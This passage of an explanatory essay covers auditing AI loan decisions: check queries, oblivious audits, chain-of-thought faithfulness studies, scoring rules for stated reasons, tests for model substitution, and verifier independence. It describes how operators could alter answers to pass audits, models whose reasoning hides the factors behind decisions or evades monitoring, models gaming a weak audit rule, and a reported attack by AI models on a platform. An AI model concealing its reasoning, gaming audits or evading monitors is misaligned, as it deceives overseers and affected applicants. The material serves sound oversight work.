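To catch the lender, the auditor can include some check queries. A check query, also called a canary, is a test case whose true answer the auditor already knows. A single altered answer to one of them exposes the lender. The lender may recognise some check queries and answer those honestly, so each has an effectiveness q, the probability that the lender cannot tell it from the other applications. If the lender alters m of its n answers and the auditor has k check queries, the probability of exposure is

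1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

With five check queries, an effectiveness of 0.8 and two altered answers out of 400, this comes to about 2%.

The auditor needs a reliable source of true answers. The paper suggests paying people to label cases or sending queries through the operator's public service. Paid labellers are not much help with loans, because they can't know what a lender's model would decide, and an honest lender that disagreed with them would look dishonest. Applicants' signed receipts would be better evidence. If five past applicants privately give the auditor their receipts, the auditor knows what the lender decided for each and can include their applications in the test.

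This works only if the lender still uses the same version of its model and cannot guess who helped the auditor. If the other 395 applications were invented, the lender could find the five real ones by searching its own records. The auditor should therefore take all 400 from past applicants and avoid check queries based on people who have complained.

### Hiding which answers count

The paper's main proposal is an oblivious audit, in which the lender doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will use. It has three steps:

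1. The auditor and lender agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. Either side can propose the set and the other can ask for additions or deletions, until it resembles the lender's real customers.
2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 applications and commits to the full list of decisions without showing it to the auditor.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves the decisions on them, without the lender learning which 400 it picked.

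The last step relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without its owner learning which item it was. Suppose the list contains only four decisions, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means approved, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes down 0, 0, 1, 0, with the 1 marking the decision it wants, and encrypts each number separately so that all four look random to the lender. The encryption lets the lender multiply these hidden numbers by its decisions and add up the results without decrypting anything. The lender therefore calculates

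1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1

in encrypted form and sends the result to the auditor, who decrypts it. The lender has done the same work for every decision on its list, so it has no clue which one the auditor wanted.

The commitment prevents the lender from changing its decisions during the audit. The lender also doesn't have to run its model on encrypted applications, which would take much more computation. In the paper's tests, retrieving one item from a 128-kilobyte database took about a thousandth of a second and 8 kilobytes of data. A database of that size can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and fetching 400 of them would take less than half a second, not counting setup.

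The paper also claims that the auditor learns only the decisions it asked for, which seems too strong. To save time, the software arranges the decisions in a grid, and the auditor's encrypted request selects a whole column. The lender's reply includes every decision in that column, and the auditor can decrypt them all with its key. A lender worried about someone copying its model would want a version that hides the decisions the auditor didn't ask for.

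### How much protection the auditor gains

The paper illustrates its method with 400 audited cases, 2,000 candidates, equal numbers from each group, and up to five check queries with an effectiveness of 0.8. Its Theorem 1 gives a number of altered answers for a lender that wants to pass with probability 1 − δ:

m = ( |d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min) ) · N_min

Here d is the gap in the whole candidate set, and N_min is the number of candidates from the smaller group. For a gap 0.01 above the tolerance and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 altered answers after rounding up. Five check queries would detect alteration on this scale about 37% of the time, compared with 2% for the known audit set.

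This comparison makes the method look stronger than it is. The square root in the formula is the lender's safety margin. Since the lender doesn't know which 400 decisions count, it has to bring the gap among all 2,000 well below the tolerance to be confident of passing. Without the margin, it would alter 10 answers out of 2,000. That is the same 0.5% as two out of 400, so the check queries would expose it just as rarely. As long as both sets contain the same proportions of men and women, the larger set adds protection only through this margin.

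The theorem also shows only that a certain reduction in the gap is enough to pass with 95% probability, so the lender may need to alter far fewer answers. An appendix uses a tighter margin that accounts for the limited number of candidates, which lowers the number of altered answers from 220 to 198 and the probability of exposure to about 34%. Both figures assume a lenient regulator. A gap cannot fall below zero, so 220 makes sense only if the regulator tolerates a gap of at least 0.21.

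Standard sampling calculations give a more realistic answer. If the auditor draws 200 men and 200 women from 1,000 of each, the gap it measures varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of about 0.044. The table applies this calculation to a lender with a true gap of 0.11 and a tolerance of 0.10.

| Audit set | Altered answers | Chance of passing if not exposed | Chance of exposure with five check queries |
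|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2 of 400 | Certain | 2% |
| Hidden | None | Over 40% | None |
| Hidden | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden | About 80 of 2,000 | About 95% | 15% |
| Hidden | 110 of 2,000, closing the whole gap | About 98% | 20% |

Hiding the audit set is still worthwhile because it raises the chance of exposure from 2% to 15% for a dishonest lender that wants to be fairly sure of passing. With 50 check queries, the chance would rise from about 18% to about 80%.

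However, 400 cases are too few to reliably detect an excess of 0.01. A lender that exceeds the limit by this much and alters no answers would pass more than 40% of the time by luck. An honest lender with a gap of 0.09, which is within the limit, would fail about 40% of the time. To measure the gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the auditor would need nearly 40,000 cases from a much larger candidate set. Asking openly for all 2,000 decisions would remove the sampling error within that set, but the lender could then guarantee a pass by altering only 10 answers.

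### Results on credit and criminal records

The paper also applied its formulas to models trained on real data. One dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers, and the models predict which will miss payments. Another, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants, and the models predict who will reoffend. In each case, the audit set was half the candidate set, the tolerance was half the model's gap, and the operator wanted an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. The last two columns assume 50 check queries.

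| Data and groups compared | Gap | Altered answers, known set | Altered answers, hidden set | Exposure, known set | Exposure, hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
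| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |

Exposure nearly doubles in the credit rows because of how the paper set up the comparison. In every row, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the operator cannot reach the target in Theorem 1. The paper then counts the answers an operator would have to alter to close the whole gap, but in the known audit it counts only those needed to close half. Closing twice as much of the gap means altering twice the proportion of answers, which roughly doubles the chance of exposure when that chance is small.

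The number of check queries makes a bigger difference than hiding the audit set. For gender in the credit data, hiding the audit set raised the operator's chance of exposure from 20% to 36%, while increasing the check queries from five to 50 raised it from 4% to 36%. Exposure also depends on the balance between the groups. In a third dataset, of social media posts, the smaller language group made up about 8% of the candidates, and even 50 check queries exposed the operator less than 3% of the time. The paper therefore suggests choosing candidate sets with enough people from each group and sampling each group separately.

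None of this helps if the candidates differ greatly from the lender's customers, because the lender can see the whole candidate set and could still give false answers throughout. An auditor could hide the applications by having the lender run its model on encrypted versions, but the paper describes this as too demanding for now.

### Using what the auditor already knows

A check query requires the auditor to know what the lender's model really decided. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor who knows only what the correct answers would be, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. They define an auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect to see, given its knowledge of the task. In the version they study most closely, the auditor has a dataset D_a with correct answers, and expects an honest model h to have an error L below some threshold τ:

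H_a = { h : L(h, D_a) < τ }

If the lender's answers show no gap between men and women but are wrong too often, the auditor concludes that the lender has altered them.

The auditor must keep this prior secret. If the lender knows which models the auditor would accept and at least one of them is fair, it can give that model's answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this strategy defeats any prior the lender knows. An auditor who relies on a public dataset for the prior is therefore easy to fool.

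Their main theorem calculates how often a secret dataset exposes the lender. It treats the lender's answers to n cases as a point in n-dimensional space. The answers the auditor would accept as honest form a ball of radius τ around the correct answers, and the perfectly fair answers form a flat surface at distance δ from the centre. A dishonest lender moves from its real answers to the nearest fair ones, and the auditor catches it if that point lies outside the ball. If the lender's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the probability of catching it is

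P = 1 − (1/W_n) · [ ∫₀^arccos(δ/τ) sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

where W_n is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The published theorem has a minus sign between the two terms in square brackets, but the derivation in its appendix leads to a plus, and the minus can produce probabilities above 1. The stated lower bound on P relies on the same minus sign, so it does not hold either.

With 100 cases, the corrected formula gives the auditor about a 75% chance of catching the lender if δ is a fifth of τ, and about a 20% chance if δ is a tenth of τ. If the correct answers are perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches the lender. The method therefore works best when the correct answers differ between the groups and an honest model makes few errors.

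Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with models that predicted employment from US census data and others that predicted traits such as smiling from celebrity photographs. They based the threshold on the accuracy of the best model they could train for each task. Without the threshold, operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With the threshold and up to 5,000 audited cases, the gap an operator could hide fell towards zero for smiling. In the other three tests, operators could still hide some of the gap.

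They attribute this to how easy smiles are to recognise. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so altered answers stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict. The credit card models in the oblivious audit experiments were right about 82% of the time, so an auditor should expect about 72 honest errors in 400 answers and would hardly notice two more. The auditor also has correct answers only for people who got loans, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

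A regulator could build a secret dataset from other lenders' repayment records, but would have to replace those records whenever a lender might have worked out which ones they were. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that any single audit has limited value because the operator can change its model afterwards. A commitment to the model would reveal such a change.

### Fair outcomes and true reasons

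These experiments test outcomes, so, like proofs of fairness, they don't show whether the refused applicant's letter is true. A lender with equal approval rates could still give false reasons in every letter. Another might fail the audit while telling every applicant the truth, for instance if the women who applied had lower incomes and the letters gave income as the reason.

Check queries give some support to the model claim in her letter, because they can reveal that the lender answers auditors differently from customers. They would help an auditor who runs LIME or paired tests through the lender's official test service just as much.

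The oblivious audit can handle other measures of fairness, provided the auditor can work out how much one altered answer could change the result. But a lender could defeat it if the auditor used it to test counterfactuals. The auditor could collect 2,000 refusal letters, change each application as the letter suggests, and secretly retrieve 400 of the lender's new decisions. The lender, however, wrote the letters and knows that it promised an approval in each one, so it could approve all 2,000 applications without knowing which 400 the auditor would choose. The auditor would also struggle to find check queries, because no customer has ever submitted the altered applications.

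To check stated reasons, the auditor needs a method that ties each answer to the committed model, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a test in an enclave. It can reduce the work by picking letters at random after the lender has sent them. The lender then has to prove only those letters, but it can't know in advance which ones will be picked. The auditor also needs a rule for scoring reasons that are vaguer than a counterfactual.

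## Checking the reasons a language model gives

Reasons written in ordinary prose are harder to score than a counterfactual, and a language model can produce them for any decision. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the refused applicant's file, decides on the loan, and writes the letter. The letter cites her low income and her recent job. It is another output of the model, and nothing in how the model works ensures that it describes how the decision was reached, even though it reads as if it does.

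### Why a rationale is not a record

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. If the model refuses an application before giving its reasons, the reasons are simply words that plausibly follow the application and the refusal. Refusal letters often mention income, so a model trained on ordinary text can write a convincing letter that cites income whether or not income affected its decision.

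Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The decision can depend on this reasoning, because the model uses its earlier words to generate the next ones, but the model also still uses the application itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. If the applicant's postcode affects the decision through the shortcut, the reasoning can mention only her income and still look complete.

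*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how models solving multi-step maths problems sometimes write down a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Following the steps as written would not give that answer, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

An auditor who can edit a model's written reasoning can test whether the decision depends on it by changing a passage and letting the model finish. For example, if the model still refuses a loan after the auditor rewrites the passage about the applicant's income, the decision probably did not depend on that passage.

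### How often the reasoning leaves something out

To measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should include the hint. In a 2025 experiment, the hint appeared in the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

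Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A text hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these, a separate language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

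The rate varied greatly with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

Classifying the same cases a second way also changed the overall rate, from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure, partly, Young thinks, because the new hints were more explicit. These experiments therefore show that omissions are common, but their results can't be used to predict how many refusal letters would contain one.

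The applicant would normally see only the letter, not the reasoning that came before it. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the model, the model mentioned it only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time and nowhere 11.8% of the time. Young told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to mention anything else. Even so, a lender should store the reasoning with each decision record, because an auditor may find a factor there that is missing from the letter.

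Some researchers dispute what hint experiments show. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint did not affect that answer. Its tests used only small models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most hint experiments plant one known cue and look for one expected effect. When a model decides a real loan application, nobody knows in advance which detail to look for.

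### Hidden factors in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden factors without planting any. They asked seven language models to approve or reject each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model read 30 of the applications and suggested factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, software wrote two versions of an application, one emphasising the factor and the other removing or reversing it.

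A factor counted as an unverbalised bias if the changed decisions favoured one version more often than chance would explain, and if the factor was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of those decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, the reasoning for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while the reasoning for the approval said good credit outweighed the same ratio. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points without citing gender. Two versions of Google's Gemma favoured applicants who wrote formally or had good English.

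To test the method, the researchers told one model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and wrongly flagged none of the 40 cases where the model stated its preference openly. But it can find only factors that a person or model has suggested. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic effect, so an unverbalised bias may be lawful and even reasonable.

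All seven models date from 2025, and newer models do not necessarily reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing, for instance by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm.

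Written reasons still carry some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanations, although the size of the benefit depended on the type of alteration. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that would alter their decisions. But one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human ones while making them less faithful, so a more convincing explanation may be a less reliable guide to the decision.

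Models are also poor at finding the smallest change that would alter their decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the changes they suggested usually worked but were far larger than necessary. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £90,000 when £45,000 would have been enough.

### Scoring a report against the model's behaviour

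An auditor with black-box access can check a language model's reasons by asking for them in a form that experiments can test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* divides the input into m factors, such as income, length of employment and postcode. After giving its decision, the model must assign each factor j a number p_j from 0 (no influence) to 1 (decisive).

The auditor then replaces one factor at a time and runs the model again. The influence of factor j is the probability that a replacement changes the decision:

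Δ_j = Pr[ M(x with factor j replaced by v) ≠ M(x) ]

Here M is the model, x is the original application, and v is a random value from a chosen set of replacements. If the auditor tries ten other lengths of employment and four of them change the decision, the estimated influence, D_j, is 0.4.

The Counterfactual Brier Score adds up the squared differences between the report and the estimates, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

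CBS = −Σ (p_j − D_j)²

Dividing by m and adding 1 gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, two candidates apply for a job in which punctuality matters. A White man, aged 28, is on time for the interview but has only three years' experience. A Black woman, aged 35, has five years' experience but arrives five minutes late. When asked who will probably get the job, the model picks the man.

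| Factor | Model's report | Measured influence | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | 1.00 |

The report scores −1.00, or 0.80 when normalised. This is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knows nothing about the model can score at least 0.75 by giving 0.5 for every factor. No squared difference can then exceed 0.25.

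### Why checking only the stated reasons backfires

Each replacement requires another run of the model, so an auditor may be able to check only some of the factors. If the auditor divides k checks in proportion to each factor's reported importance, p_j, then factor j receives k·p_j/Σp checks on average, and a factor with a reported importance of zero receives none. A lender whose model relies on postcode can therefore avoid a check on postcode by leaving it out of the report.

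The rule can reward omissions even when the lender has nothing unlawful to hide. Suppose that changing the length of employment alters the decision half the time, and the report correctly lists its effect as 0.5. With three replacements, the auditor's estimate will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an accurate report never matches it exactly. The average penalty is Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n, or 0.083 in this case, where n is the number of replacements. Reporting zero avoids both the check and the penalty. If a regulator fined lenders for low scores, a lender could save money by training its model to report fewer factors.

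This incentive exists only for factors with an influence strictly between 0 and 1. In the hiring example, every influence is exactly 0 or 1, so a truthful report loses nothing and an empty report scores the same. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because it rewards reporting factors that have no influence.

The paper's remedy is to spend part of the budget regardless of the report. If α is the reserved share and the auditor spreads it evenly, the expected number of checks on factor j is

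α·k/m + (1 − α)·k·p_j/Σp

If an auditor makes two checks over five factors and reserves none of the budget, a postcode reported as zero is never checked. Reserving 20% of the budget raises the chance of checking it to 0.2 × 2/5, or 8%. That is low for a single letter, but an auditor who examined 50 letters this way would have about a 98% chance of checking postcode at least once.

### What Theorem 5 proves

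Theorem 5 compares a fully truthful report with a report of zero for every factor. It proves that the truthful report has the higher expected score whenever α exceeds a threshold, α*:

α* = 1/(1 + B), where B = (ΣΔ_j · ΣΔ_j²) / (m · ΣΔ_j c_j)

Here c_j is the average penalty for noise, Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n.

Reserving 10% is enough to meet this threshold in almost all of the paper's test cases, but the threshold can be higher. If each of five factors changes the decision half the time and the auditor tries three replacements per factor, the formula gives a threshold of 25%, so the empty report would still score better with 20% reserved. Trying ten replacements per factor would lower the threshold to about 9%.

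The theorem also does not rule out that a partly false report could score better than a truthful one. In the paper's simulations, truthful reports scored better than every partial distortion tested once the reserve reached 10%. However, the paper's formula for the expected score implies that a slight distortion can score better than the truth. Suppose there are two factors with influences of 0.5 and 1, three replacements per factor, one check and a 20% reserve. Reporting 0.45 instead of 0.5 for the weaker factor then lowers the expected penalty by about 2%.

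Choosing every check without regard to the report removes this incentive too. The paper proves that the truthful report then has a higher expected score than any other, as long as every factor has some chance of being checked. Checking two of five factors at random would give each a 40% chance. A regulator worried about hidden factors should probably prefer this rule, although it uses more checks on factors that don't matter.

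### Tests on five models

The paper tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four public benchmarks. With three replacements per factor, this took about 70,000 queries. The table gives the average normalised scores.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA | Questions about ten paragraphs | 0.783 |
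| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with a list of facts | 0.458 |

On BBQ and StrategyQA, the average report did worse than giving 0.5 for everything. On BBQ, the closest of the four to a loan decision, the reports often understated the influence of identity. The high score on GSM8K is less surprising, since changing a number in an arithmetic problem usually changes the answer.

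The researchers also used influences measured in 4,000 cases to calculate which reports would score best under each rule. When the checks depended on the report, the best strategy left out 36.9% of the factors. The best strategy was always truthful when the checks were independent of the report, and truthful about 98% of the time with a 10% reserve.

The language models followed these incentives almost perfectly when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, but adapted much less when it only described the rule. Current models therefore seem unlikely to exploit a weak audit rule on their own, but a lender could train or instruct its model to do so.

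### When a changed answer misleads

In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the maths part of a job interview and John does well. The model answered that John is good at maths and reported that gender had no influence, but changing the identity factor changed its answer. This suggests a hidden stereotype but doesn't establish one, because the standard replacement for BBQ swaps attributes between the two people. If it swapped their names, Helen would be the one who did well, and an unprejudiced model would change its answer too.

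Replacements can also make an application inconsistent. If the auditor raises the applicant's income to £45,000 but leaves a sentence saying she earns £2,500 a month, the model may refuse her because the figures conflict. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen for changes that altered more than the intended factor. This screening removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test but still missed some bad replacements. An auditor should therefore publish the replacements, so that the lender and the applicant can object to unrealistic ones.

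Changing one factor at a time misses combinations. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either a low income or a bad postcode, and the applicant has both. Changing only her income or only her postcode leaves the refusal in place, so neither factor appears to have any influence, although together they caused the refusal. Testing pairs of factors would reveal this, but the number of pairs rises from 10 with five factors to 190 with 20.

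Randomness in a model's output can make an irrelevant detail appear to influence a decision. Language models often choose among likely tokens at random, so the same application can receive different decisions. If the model approves the applicant in 10% of runs, changing an irrelevant detail will appear to reverse her refusal 10% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to run both the original and the changed application many times and compare their approval rates. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% fairly reliably takes about 200 runs of each version. The paper's experiments were run with random choice turned off, which avoids this problem, but the results may not hold for models that use it.

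An unannounced model update during the test has a similar effect. If the auditor runs the original application on Monday and the altered ones on Tuesday, a new version released overnight could account for every difference. Mixing the original and altered applications in random order throughout the test makes such a change easier to notice.

### Which language model is answering?

A lender that buys access to a language model through a reseller may not know which model it is using. The reseller could answer some requests with a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches between models, and notes that some could be mistakes.

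*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this using only the text of the replies. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so the test works for open models. The auditor runs that model on each reply to measure how improbable the words would be if the model had written them, adjusts for the service's overall level of randomness, since honest providers use different settings, and counts the replies that remain highly improbable.

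The company tried the test on 26 apparently honest services, using 200 requests each time, and it wrongly flagged any given service in at most 6.9% of trials. The company also simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a different model. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. But under ordinary user settings, it never caught one older release of the same model answering 10% of requests, and caught it in only 7% of trials when it answered a quarter of them. The test could therefore miss a switch from version 6 to version 5, which could matter to the applicant.

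For closed models, an auditor can compare a service with a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, do this by asking factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Their test caught all 155 model substitutions they considered economically relevant and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with their references. Testing a service that claims to offer GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has recorded the reference answers.

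These tests are harder to apply to a lender's finished system. The lender will have added its own instructions to the model, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that such instructions can cause text-based tests to flag honest providers as dishonest. *AgentProv* instead compares which software tools a model uses, but this would help only if the lender's system used tools. The system might also accept only loan applications, which would rule out trivia questions. A dishonest provider that recognised the test requests could also send only those to the genuine model.

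Even a reliable test identifies only the model in use today. To learn which model was used to refuse her application, the applicant needs evidence from the day of the decision. A lender that rents a closed model cannot commit to weights it has never held, so the developer would have to sign each answer along with a record of the model version that produced it. The applicant could keep that signature with her receipt, but she would still be relying on the developer's word unless a proof or an enclave backed it up.

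## Who chooses, pays and checks the verifiers

Somebody has to run each check of the refused applicant's letter, or at least review the software that runs it. An auditor, a regulator's employee or a consumer group's expert can act as a verifier. But if the lender chooses and pays every verifier, the applicant may still be relying on the lender's word, however many verifiers approve the letter.

### Why three verifiers can be little better than two

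Suppose each of three verifiers has a 10% chance of approving a false letter because somebody has bribed, misled or hacked it. If they fail independently, all three approve a false letter 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose the lender pays all three, and there is a 5% chance that it uses this power to make them all approve a false letter. All three then approve at least 5% of false letters, at least 50 times as many as when they fail independently.

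The table shows how often every verifier approves a false letter, if each of them still fails 10% of the time overall.

| Number of verifiers | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

If the same party pays every verifier, adding a second one nearly halves the risk, but adding more barely reduces it further. The regulator would do better to spend the money on ending the verifiers' dependence on a single payer.

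Verifiers can also fail together because they use the same software or the same copy of the lender's records. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article on a California state senator's website, the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as those in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but a second investigator with the same sponsor and model would have been a weaker check on METR than one with a different sponsor and model.

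### An experiment with polluting factories

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they hired and paid.

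The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Even the average price was less than the required measurements cost at most plants, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

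All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but not when it would happen.
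- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeat checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, made most of the reduction.

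Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that how the regulator arranged the audits mattered more than which auditors took part.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have other evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

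A factory's pollution changes from week to week, but another verifier can repeat the calculation behind a refusal letter years later, and should still get 0.58, if the lender has committed to version 6 of its model and to the applicant's inputs. Repeat checks should therefore deter false results well. If a verifier falsified ten results and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance of at least one recheck would be 89%.

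Other parts of the system might work less well for AI. Two verifiers can reasonably disagree about which changes to an application are realistic, and paying them for accuracy could then lead them to copy the habits of whoever repeats their checks. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent firms. The fall in pollution probably depended on the regulator often punishing plants when it had evidence against them. Better audits may not make lenders' letters more truthful if lenders face no penalty for false ones.

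The trial is strong evidence that audits can fail badly when the client chooses and pays the auditor, and that a package of reforms can correct this. It is much weaker evidence for adopting just one of the reforms.

### What New York City learned

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to arrange an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use these tools (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

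Few employers seem to have published anything. In their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to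 the comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so it was worst at finding employers who had ignored the law completely.

A lender could avoid checks in the same way by never admitting that a model scored the applicant. Regulators therefore need a way to find unreported systems, such as inspecting a random sample of lenders, whether or not they report using a model.

### What California and Illinois will require

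California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Companies do not have to hire one. Those that do may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI systems. They may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, but reasonable pay from the client does not count as such an interest. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

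The limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as AB 1405 went through the legislature. Earlier versions banned an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed further restrictions. The final version bans people from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants a job with the client can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends.

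Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

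| Law | What the verifier examines | Who hires or pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Bias in hiring and promotion tools | The employer arranges the audit | The public |
| California, SB 813 | Risks of an AI system | A company may choose to hire and pay a verifier | No duty to publish |
| California, AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company may pay | The audited company |
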